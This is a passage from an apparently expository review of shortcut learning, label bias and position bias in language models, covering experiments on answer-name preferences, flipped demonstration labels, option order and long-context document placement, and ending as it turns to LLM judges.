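Without any hints, the system found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including two known ones, word overlap and negation. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. The strength of a correlation in the data therefore does not reliably show what a model has learned, which supports the distinction between spurious correlations and shortcuts.

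The system also found strong patterns in film reviews, mostly words of praise or complaint, and its tests indicated that BERT exploited none of the 13 it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the check works, because such words are a legitimate part of sentiment. The result may be weaker evidence than they suggest, because an edit that removes "wonderful" and keeps the review positive will often have to substitute another word of praise. The prediction would then probably stay the same whether or not the model judges by single words.

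In the causal test, an edit can also change more than the intended pattern. When several patterns occur together, the system removes them all at once, so $\Delta p$ may overstate the effect of any one of them. In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label. UNMASK also cannot find shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple true-or-false rule, such as a topic or a tone. So far it has confirmed shortcuts only in BERT and RoBERTa, small classifiers whose answer probabilities are easy to read. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, it found correlations with length and formatting, but they did not test whether any model had learned them.

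## Label bias: evidence from changing answer names and examples

Experimenters detect label bias by keeping the task the same and changing the answer names or the demonstrations, or by replacing the input with text that has no content. If the model still favors one label in that last case, the preference cannot come from the input's content.

### From token probabilities to an answer

A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A researcher can turn it into a classifier by ending the prompt where the label should go and comparing the probabilities of the label names. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, give the example of a prompt with two labelled film reviews ("Subpar acting" is Negative, "Beautiful film" is Positive) followed by a third review, "Amazing", with its label missing. The model's answer is

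$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} \; p(y \mid C, x),$$

where $L$ is the set of label names, $C$ the demonstrations and any instructions, and $x$ the new review. The model scores the word "Positive", not the category it stands for, so anything that makes the word more or less likely as a piece of text also changes the answer.

The length of a name can also affect its score, because the probability of a name with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities. A two-token name with 0.5 for each token scores 0.25 and loses to a one-token name with 0.3. Researchers often average the log-probabilities over the tokens to offset this. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Zhao and colleagues scored only the first token, which for the label "Abbreviation" is "Ab".

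Researchers usually evaluate chatbots by counting their written answers instead of reading probabilities. Those answers still come from next-token probabilities, but the probabilities depend on any reasoning the model has already written.

### Common names and repeated labels

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 prefers common category names, which they call common-token bias. They tested the model on DBPedia, a set of texts spread evenly over 14 topics. Without demonstrations, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The correlation between a name's frequency on the web and how often GPT-3 chose it was 0.67.

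Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to favor answers that are common among the examples in its prompt. When most of the example reviews were positive, a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters labeled most new reviews positive, although half were negative. In a test of factual knowledge with prompts such as "Obama was born in", the same model was given four examples and repeated one of their answers 50.2% of the time, whereas repeating was correct only 24.7% of the time. On DBPedia, going from no examples to one lowered mean accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model frequently repeated that example's category. Labels near the end of the prompt also had extra influence because of their position.

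To measure the combined preference, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased model should split its probability evenly between the labels, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. For another sentiment prompt, GPT-3 was 94% accurate when they counted a review as positive only if that label's probability exceeded 0.68 instead of 0.5. The model had ranked the reviews well, but the bias had shifted all the probabilities in one direction, which can lower accuracy even on a task the model does well.

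### Probability split between synonyms

A model can also pass over an answer name because other names for the same thing take some of its probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes asking GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. The model chooses correctly between "USA" and "Canada", but prefers "Canada" when the correct option is written as "U.S. of A.".

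Suppose the correct answer to a question is the United States, and the model gives "United States" 60%, "USA" 25%, "U.S. of A." 1% and "Canada" 5%. It has put 86% on the right country, but if the options are "U.S. of A." and "Canada", the wrong option scores five times higher. A person would treat "U.S. of A." as equivalent to "United States", but the scoring rule counts only the probability of each option's exact wording.

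To correct for a model's prior preference for some options, Holtzman and colleagues divided each option's probability by its probability without the question. This raised the largest GPT-3 model's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. But it lowered the same model's score on the easier ARC questions from 73.5% to 63.3%, so an option's prior probability is not always a distortion.

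*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition cannot change the answer if the total probability on strings outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the made-up example, when the options are "United States" and "Canada", the gap is 55 points and 35% of the probability lies elsewhere, so competition cannot change the answer. When "U.S. of A." replaces "United States", the gap is 4 points and 94% lies elsewhere, so competition could change the answer.

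### Vocabulary that points to one label

Domain-label bias, which Fei and colleagues identified, depends on the words typical of a task's texts. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, strings of random words and asked whether each was "neutral" or "hate". Random English words produced no preference. Random words drawn from a dataset of tweets for hate-speech detection produced 95% "hate". They measured the bias as

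$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in L} \left| p(y \mid x_{\text{English}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}}) \right|,$$

which comes to about 0.45 here if "no preference" means an even split.

GPT-J also labelled most of the real tweets hateful, whichever demonstrations it had, although the two classes were nearly balanced. This is stronger evidence of bias than its labels for random words, because words drawn from such a dataset may well include insults, and calling those hateful may not be a mistake. On datasets with a large domain-label bias, GPT-J rarely beat random guessing. Larger versions of GPT-3 did no better on such tasks. More demonstrations did not help either. On three tweet datasets, GPT-3 averaged 51.5 with no demonstrations, 47.4 with eight and 48.0 with sixteen, on a 100-point score that weights all classes equally.

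Fei and colleagues also found that "N/A" is not neutral. When they used it to correct GPT-J's probabilities on sentiment tasks, the corrected answers leaned towards "positive". A measured label bias therefore depends on which input the experimenter chose as empty.

### How widespread the bias was

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, measured label bias on 279 tasks in ten open models, from the Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon families. Their first measure compares the average probability of each label with an even split. Their second is the spread of accuracy across labels, divided by overall accuracy:

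$$\text{RSD} = \frac{1}{\text{acc}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i}(\text{acc}_i - \text{acc})^2}.$$

If a model gets 90% of the "yes" cases and 30% of the "no" cases right, and there are equal numbers of each, its RSD is 0.5. With two demonstrations or none, every Llama-2 model had an RSD of at least 0.6, and the versions without instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow instructions) had an RSD of around 0.9. Eight demonstrations reduced the RSD to about 0.4, and adding more barely reduced it further.

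The two measures can give different results. A model that always gives "yes" 55% and "no" 45% has nearly balanced average probabilities but never answers "no". Instruction tuning made accuracy more even across labels but often made the average probabilities less even. RSD also rises when one class is harder to recognise, so a high RSD doesn't necessarily indicate label bias.

These measurements don't show where a preference came from. Web frequency is a plausible cause of GPT-3's preference for "book", but a correlation of 0.67 explains less than half of the variation between names, and nobody retrained GPT-3 on text with different frequencies. Song and colleagues list both pretraining data and instruction tuning as possible sources. Distinguishing them requires comparing models that differ only in their training.

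### Do demonstrations teach the link between input and label?

If a model already prefers certain answers, it may learn less from its demonstrations than it appears to. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones and tested six language models on 26 datasets. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The paper counts the six as 12 models because it scores each in two ways, by the probability of the label given the input and by the probability of the input given the label.

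Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models scored the label given the input. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how to format the answer. But GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong, which conflicts with their conclusion.

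Experiments with random labels do not show whether a model ignores the labels or learns from them only weakly. Later experiments changed the labels in other ways to distinguish between these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a task with two labels.

| Labels in the demonstrations | "Subpar acting" appears with | Model that uses only what it already knows | Model that learns only from the examples |
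|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Negative | Right | Right |
| Random | Either label | Right | At chance |
| Flipped | Positive | Right | Wrong |
| Unrelated | Foo | At chance | Right, if told that "Foo" means negative |

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, compared correct, random and unrelated labels on 16 datasets, using GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. They distinguish task recognition, in which the demonstrations only help a model identify a task learned in pretraining, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. With random labels, accuracy was above chance even in the smallest models but barely rose with model size or the number of examples. With numbers as labels, accuracy rose with both, and the largest models did better with correctly assigned numbers than with random natural labels. The gains were smaller on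 NLI than on sentiment. Numbers also carried some bias, because models tended to associate "0" with negative, so the researchers randomly reassigned the numbers to classes for each test question. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models of 13 billion parameters or fewer with 16 examples, conditions in which random labels and numbers give the most similar results.

Flipped labels are a harsher test because the examples contradict what the model learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the flipped examples should score far below 50%. With all labels flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor of GPT-3, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to chance,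 and the accuracy of small models in other families hardly changed.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger. GPT-3 is an awkward case for this claim. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, but they count it as "small" because it behaves like the small models. PaLM gives cleaner evidence, since its three versions differ only in size. Instruction tuning had a mixed effect on PaLM. The tuned version, Flan-PaLM, learned "foo" and "bar" as labels better than PaLM did, but it never fell below chance on flipped labels.

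In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) disagreed with Min and colleagues and partly with Wei and colleagues. They measured both a model's accuracy and the probability it gave to each label, at every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. When a model could do the task at all, random labels nearly always made its predictions worse. The largest model they tested, LLaMA-2-70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. They suggest that Min and colleagues missed this because they measured only accuracy, stopped at 16 demonstrations, tested just one model above 20 billion parameters, and included some tasks on which the models were close to guessing.

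To rule out recall, one study had models identify the writer of private messages between two of its authors. The messages could not have been in any training data, and all but one of the models beat chance. Models can therefore learn a link between input and label from examples alone.

However, the examples could not fully replace a link the model had already learned. Contrary to the findings of Wei and colleagues, even some small models changed their predictions when the labels were flipped, but these predictions remained less certain than with the normal labels. The gap levelled off as the examples filled the prompt. Telling the model that the labels were flipped helped when there were few examples but not when there were many. With "A" and "B" as labels, both assignments were equally easy to learn, and learning was slower than with the normal labels but faster than with flipped ones. This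 ordering would be expected if the names themselves bias the model.

The two flipped-label studies can be reconciled because a small model can move a lot of probability towards the flipped label without changing its final answer, and accuracy measures only the answer. Fine-tuning can also change whether models follow flipped labels. Instruction tuning weakened this ability, but *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) restored it by fine-tuning models on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels, even though this training contained no flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that some newer small models still cannot flip their labels.

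### Yes, no and other labels in the models of 2026

Few studies measure label bias in current models, and most of the evidence concerns "yes" and "no". *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama3.1 families on balanced sets of questions. All leaned moderately towards "No". On bAbI, a reading-comprehension set, the 8-billion-parameter Llama3.1 gave one of the two answers 91% of the time and was 59% accurate. Its instruction-tuned version gave one answer 63% of the time and was 87% accurate. Larger models were also usually less biased.

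On NLI, the models strongly favoured the label "1". Since "1" always stood for entailment, they may have preferred either the digit or the entailment answer. The bias also depended on the prompt format, model and dataset. A correction worked out for one prompt format or model kept at least 80% of its benefit in only about 10% of transfers to another, and in 22% of transfers to another dataset.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences such as whether "Savir must be at the party" implies that he is probably there. A model's floor was the lower of its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0%, and one that guesses scores 50%. Only nine models exceeded 50%. Qwen3-0.6B, a very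 small model, said "yes" to almost everything and had a floor of 9.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 57.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 45.5%.

The strongest models' low scores are probably due more to the negated questions than to a fixed preference for one answer. On questions without negation, Opus 4.7 got 89% of the "yes" cases and 87% of the "no" cases right. Some negated questions are ambiguous, since "Does it not follow that...?" can be read as inviting agreement. Others have a doubtful official answer. For example, one question says that Savir *might* be at the party and asks whether it is false that he probably will be. The benchmark expects "yes", but the premise doesn't show that the claim is false, only that it doesn't follow. The bias in small models is clearer because it also appears without negation. Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the lowest level wherever they could,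 so these results do not describe how reasoning models normally work.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers reasoning and separates causes that the other two studies leave mixed. He put moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, asking in some prompts whether the model approved of an action and in others whether it opposed it. If $p_+$ is the probability of endorsing the action when that takes a "yes", and $p_-$ the probability when it takes a "no", the pull of the answer is

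$$b = p_+ - p_-.$$

A model that endorses an action 30% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second has $b = -0.6$, a strong bias towards "no". Varying the order of the two words separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Replacing the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varying which label means "yes", shows whether the model favours the affirmative answer regardless of its label.

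Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total pull of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and the rest from position. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no pull towards either word, but it had a preference of +0.42 for the affirmative verdict, which persisted when Huang changed the labels. This preference is not strictly label bias, because it does not depend on the answer's name, but a test that only compared "yes" with "no" would have missed it. Every configuration had at least one measurable pull. Some of the small pulls may be due to chance, because Huang made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, but the largest are well beyond what chance would explain.

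The pulls were strongest on dilemmas where the model was close to undecided, and they vanished where it strongly favored one answer. Label bias in these models therefore largely affects close decisions, and the figures would be smaller on questions that are easy for the model. Reasoning reduced many of the pulls. Sonnet 4.5's total pull shrank by 0.70, and its preference for arbitrary answer words fell from 0.38 to about zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the pull of the answer's position but left the pull of the answer word. Models did not always reason when asked to; at the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning in 99% of its answers.

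## Position bias: evidence from reordering the same content

The order of some items in a prompt does not affect the correct answer. Examples are the options of a multiple-choice question, the demonstrations before it, and a batch of documents from a search engine. A model is *permutation invariant* if it performs equally well regardless of the order of such items. Position bias is a departure from this invariance, and experimenters measure it by reordering the items without changing their wording.

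### Measuring the bias

In the usual test, the experimenter puts the right answer in the first position for every question, then in the second, and so on, and records the accuracy each time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, summarise the results by the gap between the best and worst positions,

$$\Delta = \max_k e_k - \min_k e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the accuracy when the right answer is in position $k$.

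Zheng and colleagues ran this kind of test on LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023, using the four-option questions of MMLU. The model got 68.2% right when the answer was always A, 54.1% when it was B, 50.1% when it was C and 41.2% when it was D, a gap of 27 points. It scored 53.1% on the original questions, where the right answers are spread across all four letters. This is almost exactly the average of the other four scores, so the normal test does not reveal the bias.

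A smaller gap between positions is not always an improvement. If LLaMA-30B's accuracy on questions with the correct answer at A fell to 54%, the gap would halve without the model getting better at anything. *Make Position Uninformative* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports accuracy at the worst position. For LLaMA-30B this is 41.2%, the score a user can count on wherever the answer is.

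The gap can also miss changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers ten two-option questions. It gets six right in either order, two only when the right option comes first, and two only when it comes last. Its accuracy is 80% in both positions, so the gap is zero, even though four of the ten answers depend on the order. A stricter measure uses the best and worst order for each question separately, which here gives accuracies of 100% and 60%, a gap of 40 points. Published gaps calculated in these two ways are not comparable.

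### The order of demonstrations

Researchers test whether the order of demonstrations in a prompt matters by rearranging them and measuring how much accuracy varies. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled film-review snippets, two positive and two negative, on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. With some orders, a model classified over 85% of new snippets correctly, and with others it got about 50%, which is chance.

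Zhao and colleagues found that labels near the end of a prompt have extra influence, but this does not seem to fully explain why order matters. If it did, some sequences of labels, such as two negatives followed by two positives, should work better than others in every model, and Lu and colleagues found no such sequence. Good orders also did not carry over between models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest, and the rankings of the 24 orders for two sizes of GPT-3 had a correlation of only 0.05.

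Most of the bad orders made the model give one label far too often. Correcting the answer probabilities for this label bias raised accuracy but still left a large spread between orders. On some tasks, accuracy varied less with larger models. On the film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 10.7 points for a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters and 0.6 points for the one with 175 billion. On a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Cost limited the larger model's tests to two sets of demonstrations.

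Accuracy varies less with the order of demonstrations in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. On average, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2.0 points when a set was reordered and about 2.3 points when it was replaced with a different set. For GPT-5 nano, the order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples. The prompts had eight or more demonstrations and many of the tasks differed from those used in 2021, so the improvement since then may not all be due to the models. The study did not include any full-size frontier models.

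### Option letters and option places

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, applied the stricter, question-by-question measure to GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4 scored 92.3% on a set of logical deduction puzzles with the options in their original order. Its score fell to 84.2% with the worst order for each question and rose to 97.3% with the best. On abstract algebra, its score ranged from 27% to 80%. The widest range was InstructGPT's 74 points on the deduction puzzles. These figures indicate how many answers depend on the order, but they overstate how much a score would vary in practice, because nobody can choose the best order for each question without knowing the answer.

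The order mattered most when a model was uncertain. Benchmarks with more errors tended to have larger gaps, and InstructGPT also changed its answer on over 60% of the questions where GPT-4 did. Many of these questions had two plausible options. One asked what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and its options included both "overpriced" and "expensive". GPT-4 was most likely to choose its leading candidate when that option came first and the runner-up came last, whereas InstructGPT was most likely to choose its leading candidate in the reverse arrangement.

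These results do not show whether the bias is toward the first position or the letter A. Zheng and colleagues separated the two effects with two changes to the prompt. For each letter, they computed the model's accuracy on questions where that letter was correct, and they measured bias as the standard deviation of these accuracies. It was 5.5 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU.

The researchers first shuffled the letters, so that the options might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter could now appear in any position, so any remaining difference between letters had to come from the letters themselves. The bias hardly changed, at 5.1 points. They then removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option in full, so that only position could influence the choice. The bias fell to 1.0. GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias therefore came mainly from the option letters rather than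 their positions.

The result was less uniform across the 20 models tested. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still strongly preferred certain answer positions after the option letters were removed. In two Llama-2 models, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three benchmarks, which suggests that the preferences for letters and for positions had been partly cancelling out. Models from the same family, trained on the same data, preferred different letters, so an excess of one letter in the training data can't fully explain the letter preferences. Asking GPT-3.5-Turbo to think step by step lowered its bias only from 5.5 to 4.5.

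For the open models, Zheng and colleagues took the letter with the highest first-token probability as the answer, instead of having the model write one. *Look at the Text* (2024) points out that this probability is sensitive to context and that a written answer may be less so. It argues that instruction-tuned models choose more robustly than the first-token results suggest. Some of the large gaps from 2023 may therefore reflect both how the model chose its answer and how researchers read it.

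### Documents in a long prompt

Chatbots that search the web have to find the relevant passage among several retrieved ones. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained one Wikipedia passage with the answer and distractors, passages that a search system rated as relevant but that lacked the answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for different positions of the answer passage in a list of 20.

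| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 16.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 4.5 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest gap. It could answer 56.1% of the questions from memory, with no documents, and was less accurate than that when the document containing the answer was in tenth place. On a subset of the questions, GPT-4 did better at every position but had a similar dip in the middle. The two models with small gaps were less accurate than GPT-3.5-Turbo at both ends of the list, and MPT-30B was less accurate at every position.

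A model might favour early documents because search engines usually list the best results first. Liu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the distractors and telling the model that the order was random. Accuracy fell slightly for answers at the very start and rose slightly elsewhere, but it still dipped for answers in the middle. The dip also remained when the distractors were random Wikipedia passages, which made the right passage much easier to spot. It even appeared in a task with almost no language, where the model had to look up a random string in a list of paired strings. With 300 pairs, one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position, while Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position.

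A spurious correlation in fine-tuning data can make a model favour certain positions. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to answer questions from 20 documents. In one version of the training data, the distractors stayed in the search system's ranked order, with the most misleading first, and in the other they were shuffled. A plausible-looking document near the top is more likely to be a distractor in the ranked version, so a model can do better by relying less on early positions. When the answer was in the first document, the model trained on ranked lists scored 53.3% and the one trained on shuffled lists scored 62.2%. When it was in the middle, their scores were almost equal. The transformer design used in nearly all language models also favours the beginning and end of a prompt, even before this fine-tuning.

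Some models do not show the U-shaped curve. Liu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 did best only when the relevant text was at the end of the prompt, while the larger versions did best when it was at either end. *HELMET* (2024), which tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, reports that models generally did best with text near the end. In the longest prompts, they often did better with text in the middle than with text at the start.

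### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now obsolete. In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the tests on eight models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and GPT-5.2. They ran all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions four times, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. The models either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first, with or without five demonstrations. For Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, they used translations of 1,425 of the questions, with a chain of thought and no demonstrations. The table shows gaps in percentage points, all measured with the models' built-in thinking mode off.

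| Model | English, direct | English, direct, 5 examples | English, chain of thought | English, chain of thought, 5 examples | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
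| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased. The smallest model is clearly the most biased in English, but among the other models, the link between size and bias is weak when they answer directly. Without demonstrations, Qwen3-235B has a larger gap than Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has about the same gap as Qwen3-32B.

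The 56.9-point gap probably reflects the demonstrations as much as the model. Without them, Qwen3-1.7B's gap was 15.3 points, and Li and colleagues suspect that the correct answers in the examples they borrowed may fall on certain letters more often than others. If so, this is the majority-label bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3. The letters stayed in alphabetical order throughout, so any of these gaps could come from a preference for a letter or for a position.

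Chain-of-thought prompting had the clearest effect. Without worked examples, it reduced the average gap in English from 8.0 to 3.5 points, but it did not change GPT-5.2's gap and increased DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 3.4. Li and colleagues describe the bias as consistently low when the prompt also includes five worked examples with reasoning, but GPT-5.2's gap in that setting was 8.1 points, its largest in English.

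The results in other languages are more erratic. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but only 4.1 in Spanish, and Qwen3-32B had a gap of 29.5 in Arabic but only 2.6 in Chinese. With 1,425 questions, chance could account for a gap of two or three points, but not for gaps as large as 20.8 or 29.5. The gaps don't follow model size or a language's distance from English, and the study does not identify a cause. DeepSeek-V4 is the only model whose gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages, and only when it wrote out its reasoning.

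Li and colleagues put the answer in one of 20 documents, as Liu and colleagues had done, with 500 questions in each of four languages. The gaps were much smaller than in 2023. GPT-5.2's gap was between 1.2 and 2.7 points. The largest gap was 9.8 points, for Qwen3-1.7B in Spanish, and DeepSeek-V4's reached 6.2 in Arabic. Most models still had a slight U-shaped curve.

Two features of the design complicate the comparison with 2023. Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random, which makes the right one easier to find than among search results on the same subject. This probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since GPT-3.5-Turbo also had a dip with random documents. The sample is also small, and because the gap can never be negative, random errors always push it up. For a model that is right 70% of the time, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 5 points across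 five independent samples of 500 questions. The actual effect is smaller because the questions were the same at every position, but differences of a point or two between models still mean little.

### Models that reason before answering

Li and colleagues also switched on the thinking mode of DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before answering. On multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy became more even across positions, while DeepSeek-V4's was already so even that it had little room to improve. On document questions, both models' accuracy became more even. They examined 65 document questions on which thinking helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In about two thirds of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or had overlooked the most relevant one.

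They call thinking models "nearly immune" to position bias, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two models by the same developer. They did not test GPT-5.2 with thinking on.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that moving a question within a long prompt greatly changed the accuracy of several thinking models. They put a grade-school maths problem at either the end or the middle of the prompt and filled the rest with other text. When the filler was maths problems with worked solutions, moving the question from the end to the middle lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, both with thinking on, by at most 4 points, even in prompts of 64,000 tokens. When the filler problems had no solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68% in prompts of only 8,000 tokens, and Kimi-K2.6 from 98% to 78%. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, another thinking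 model, fell from 100% to 44%.

The models could solve the problems, since all nine came within 4 points of their normal accuracy when Zhang and colleagues added a second copy of the question at the end of the prompt. The prompt may instead have left it unclear which of many unanswered questions to answer, in which case the last one is a reasonable guess. When the question was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems. This failure, which thinking did not prevent, is different from overlooking a document. Each condition had only 50 problems, but the position of the content still decided the answer.

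### Accuracy near the ceiling

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test, an American exam in logical reasoning and reading with five options per question. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order and in one shuffled order. No model's accuracy changed significantly. GPT-5's, for example, went from 98.8% to 98.7%.

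A non-significant result may mean only that the test was too small to detect a difference, so Ku added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of more than 2 percentage points in either direction. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three of their tests, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B passed two, and Kimi K2 Thinking passed one. Two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters passed none, although their overall scores also changed by less than a point.

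However, equal scores before and after a shuffle are weak evidence against position bias. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters both times, a model that prefers A gains some questions whose answer moves to A and loses about as many whose answer moves away. LLaMA-30B, with its 27-point gap, should score about 53% both times and could pass the equivalence test. Ku's other checks are more informative. The models chose the five letters about equally often, and GPT-5 was right in one order and wrong in the other on only five of the 1,037 questions.

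The two small models had 308 and 259 such questions. About as many changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right, which Ku takes as a sign of random variation. A letter preference would produce the same symmetry, for the reason just given. But randomness clearly played a large part, since when asked the same question five times without reordering, these models gave the same answer every time in only 35% and 45% of cases.

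High accuracy also limits how large a gap can be. If the right answers are evenly spread over $K$ positions and the average accuracy is $\bar{e}$, the gap is largest when every error falls on the same position, so

$$\Delta \le K(1-\bar{e}).$$

GPT-5 got 1.2% of the questions wrong, so with five options its gap could not exceed 6 points, however strongly it preferred one letter. For QwQ-32B, with 93.2% accuracy, the limit is 34 points, and for the two small models the formula sets no limit. The near-perfect scores therefore show that order hardly affects the strongest models on these questions, but we can't tell from them whether the underlying preference has gone. A model that is almost certain of the answer will give it despite a slight preference for A, but the same preference could determine its answer to a harder question. Consistent with this, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that order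 mattered most when models were uncertain of the answer.

Position bias can also be measured on questions with no right answer, where accuracy cannot reach a ceiling. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly an option's position influenced four small models' economic choices. With a chain of thought, the estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 for Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen 3 8B it went from 0.31 to −1.14, a stronger effect in the opposite direction. In Huang's moral dilemmas, by contrast, maximum reasoning nearly removed the effect of position in Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model. Reasoning may reduce position bias on exam questions largely because it makes the model more certain of the right answer, which cannot happen when there is no right answer.

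## Evidence from models used as judges, question writers and agents

Developers also use language models for work that has no answer key, such as comparing two chatbot responses, writing an exam or choosing which weather service to call. A shortcut can then determine which response wins or which company's service is used.

### Judges that compare two responses

A judge is a model that picks the better of two responses in place of a human rater. To test for order bias, experimenters show it the same pair twice, in opposite orders. If it picks the first position both times, it has chosen a different response each time, so one of its verdicts must be wrong. The 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, an early test of chatbots, found strong agreement between GPT-4 and human raters but also biases towards certain positions and longer answers.

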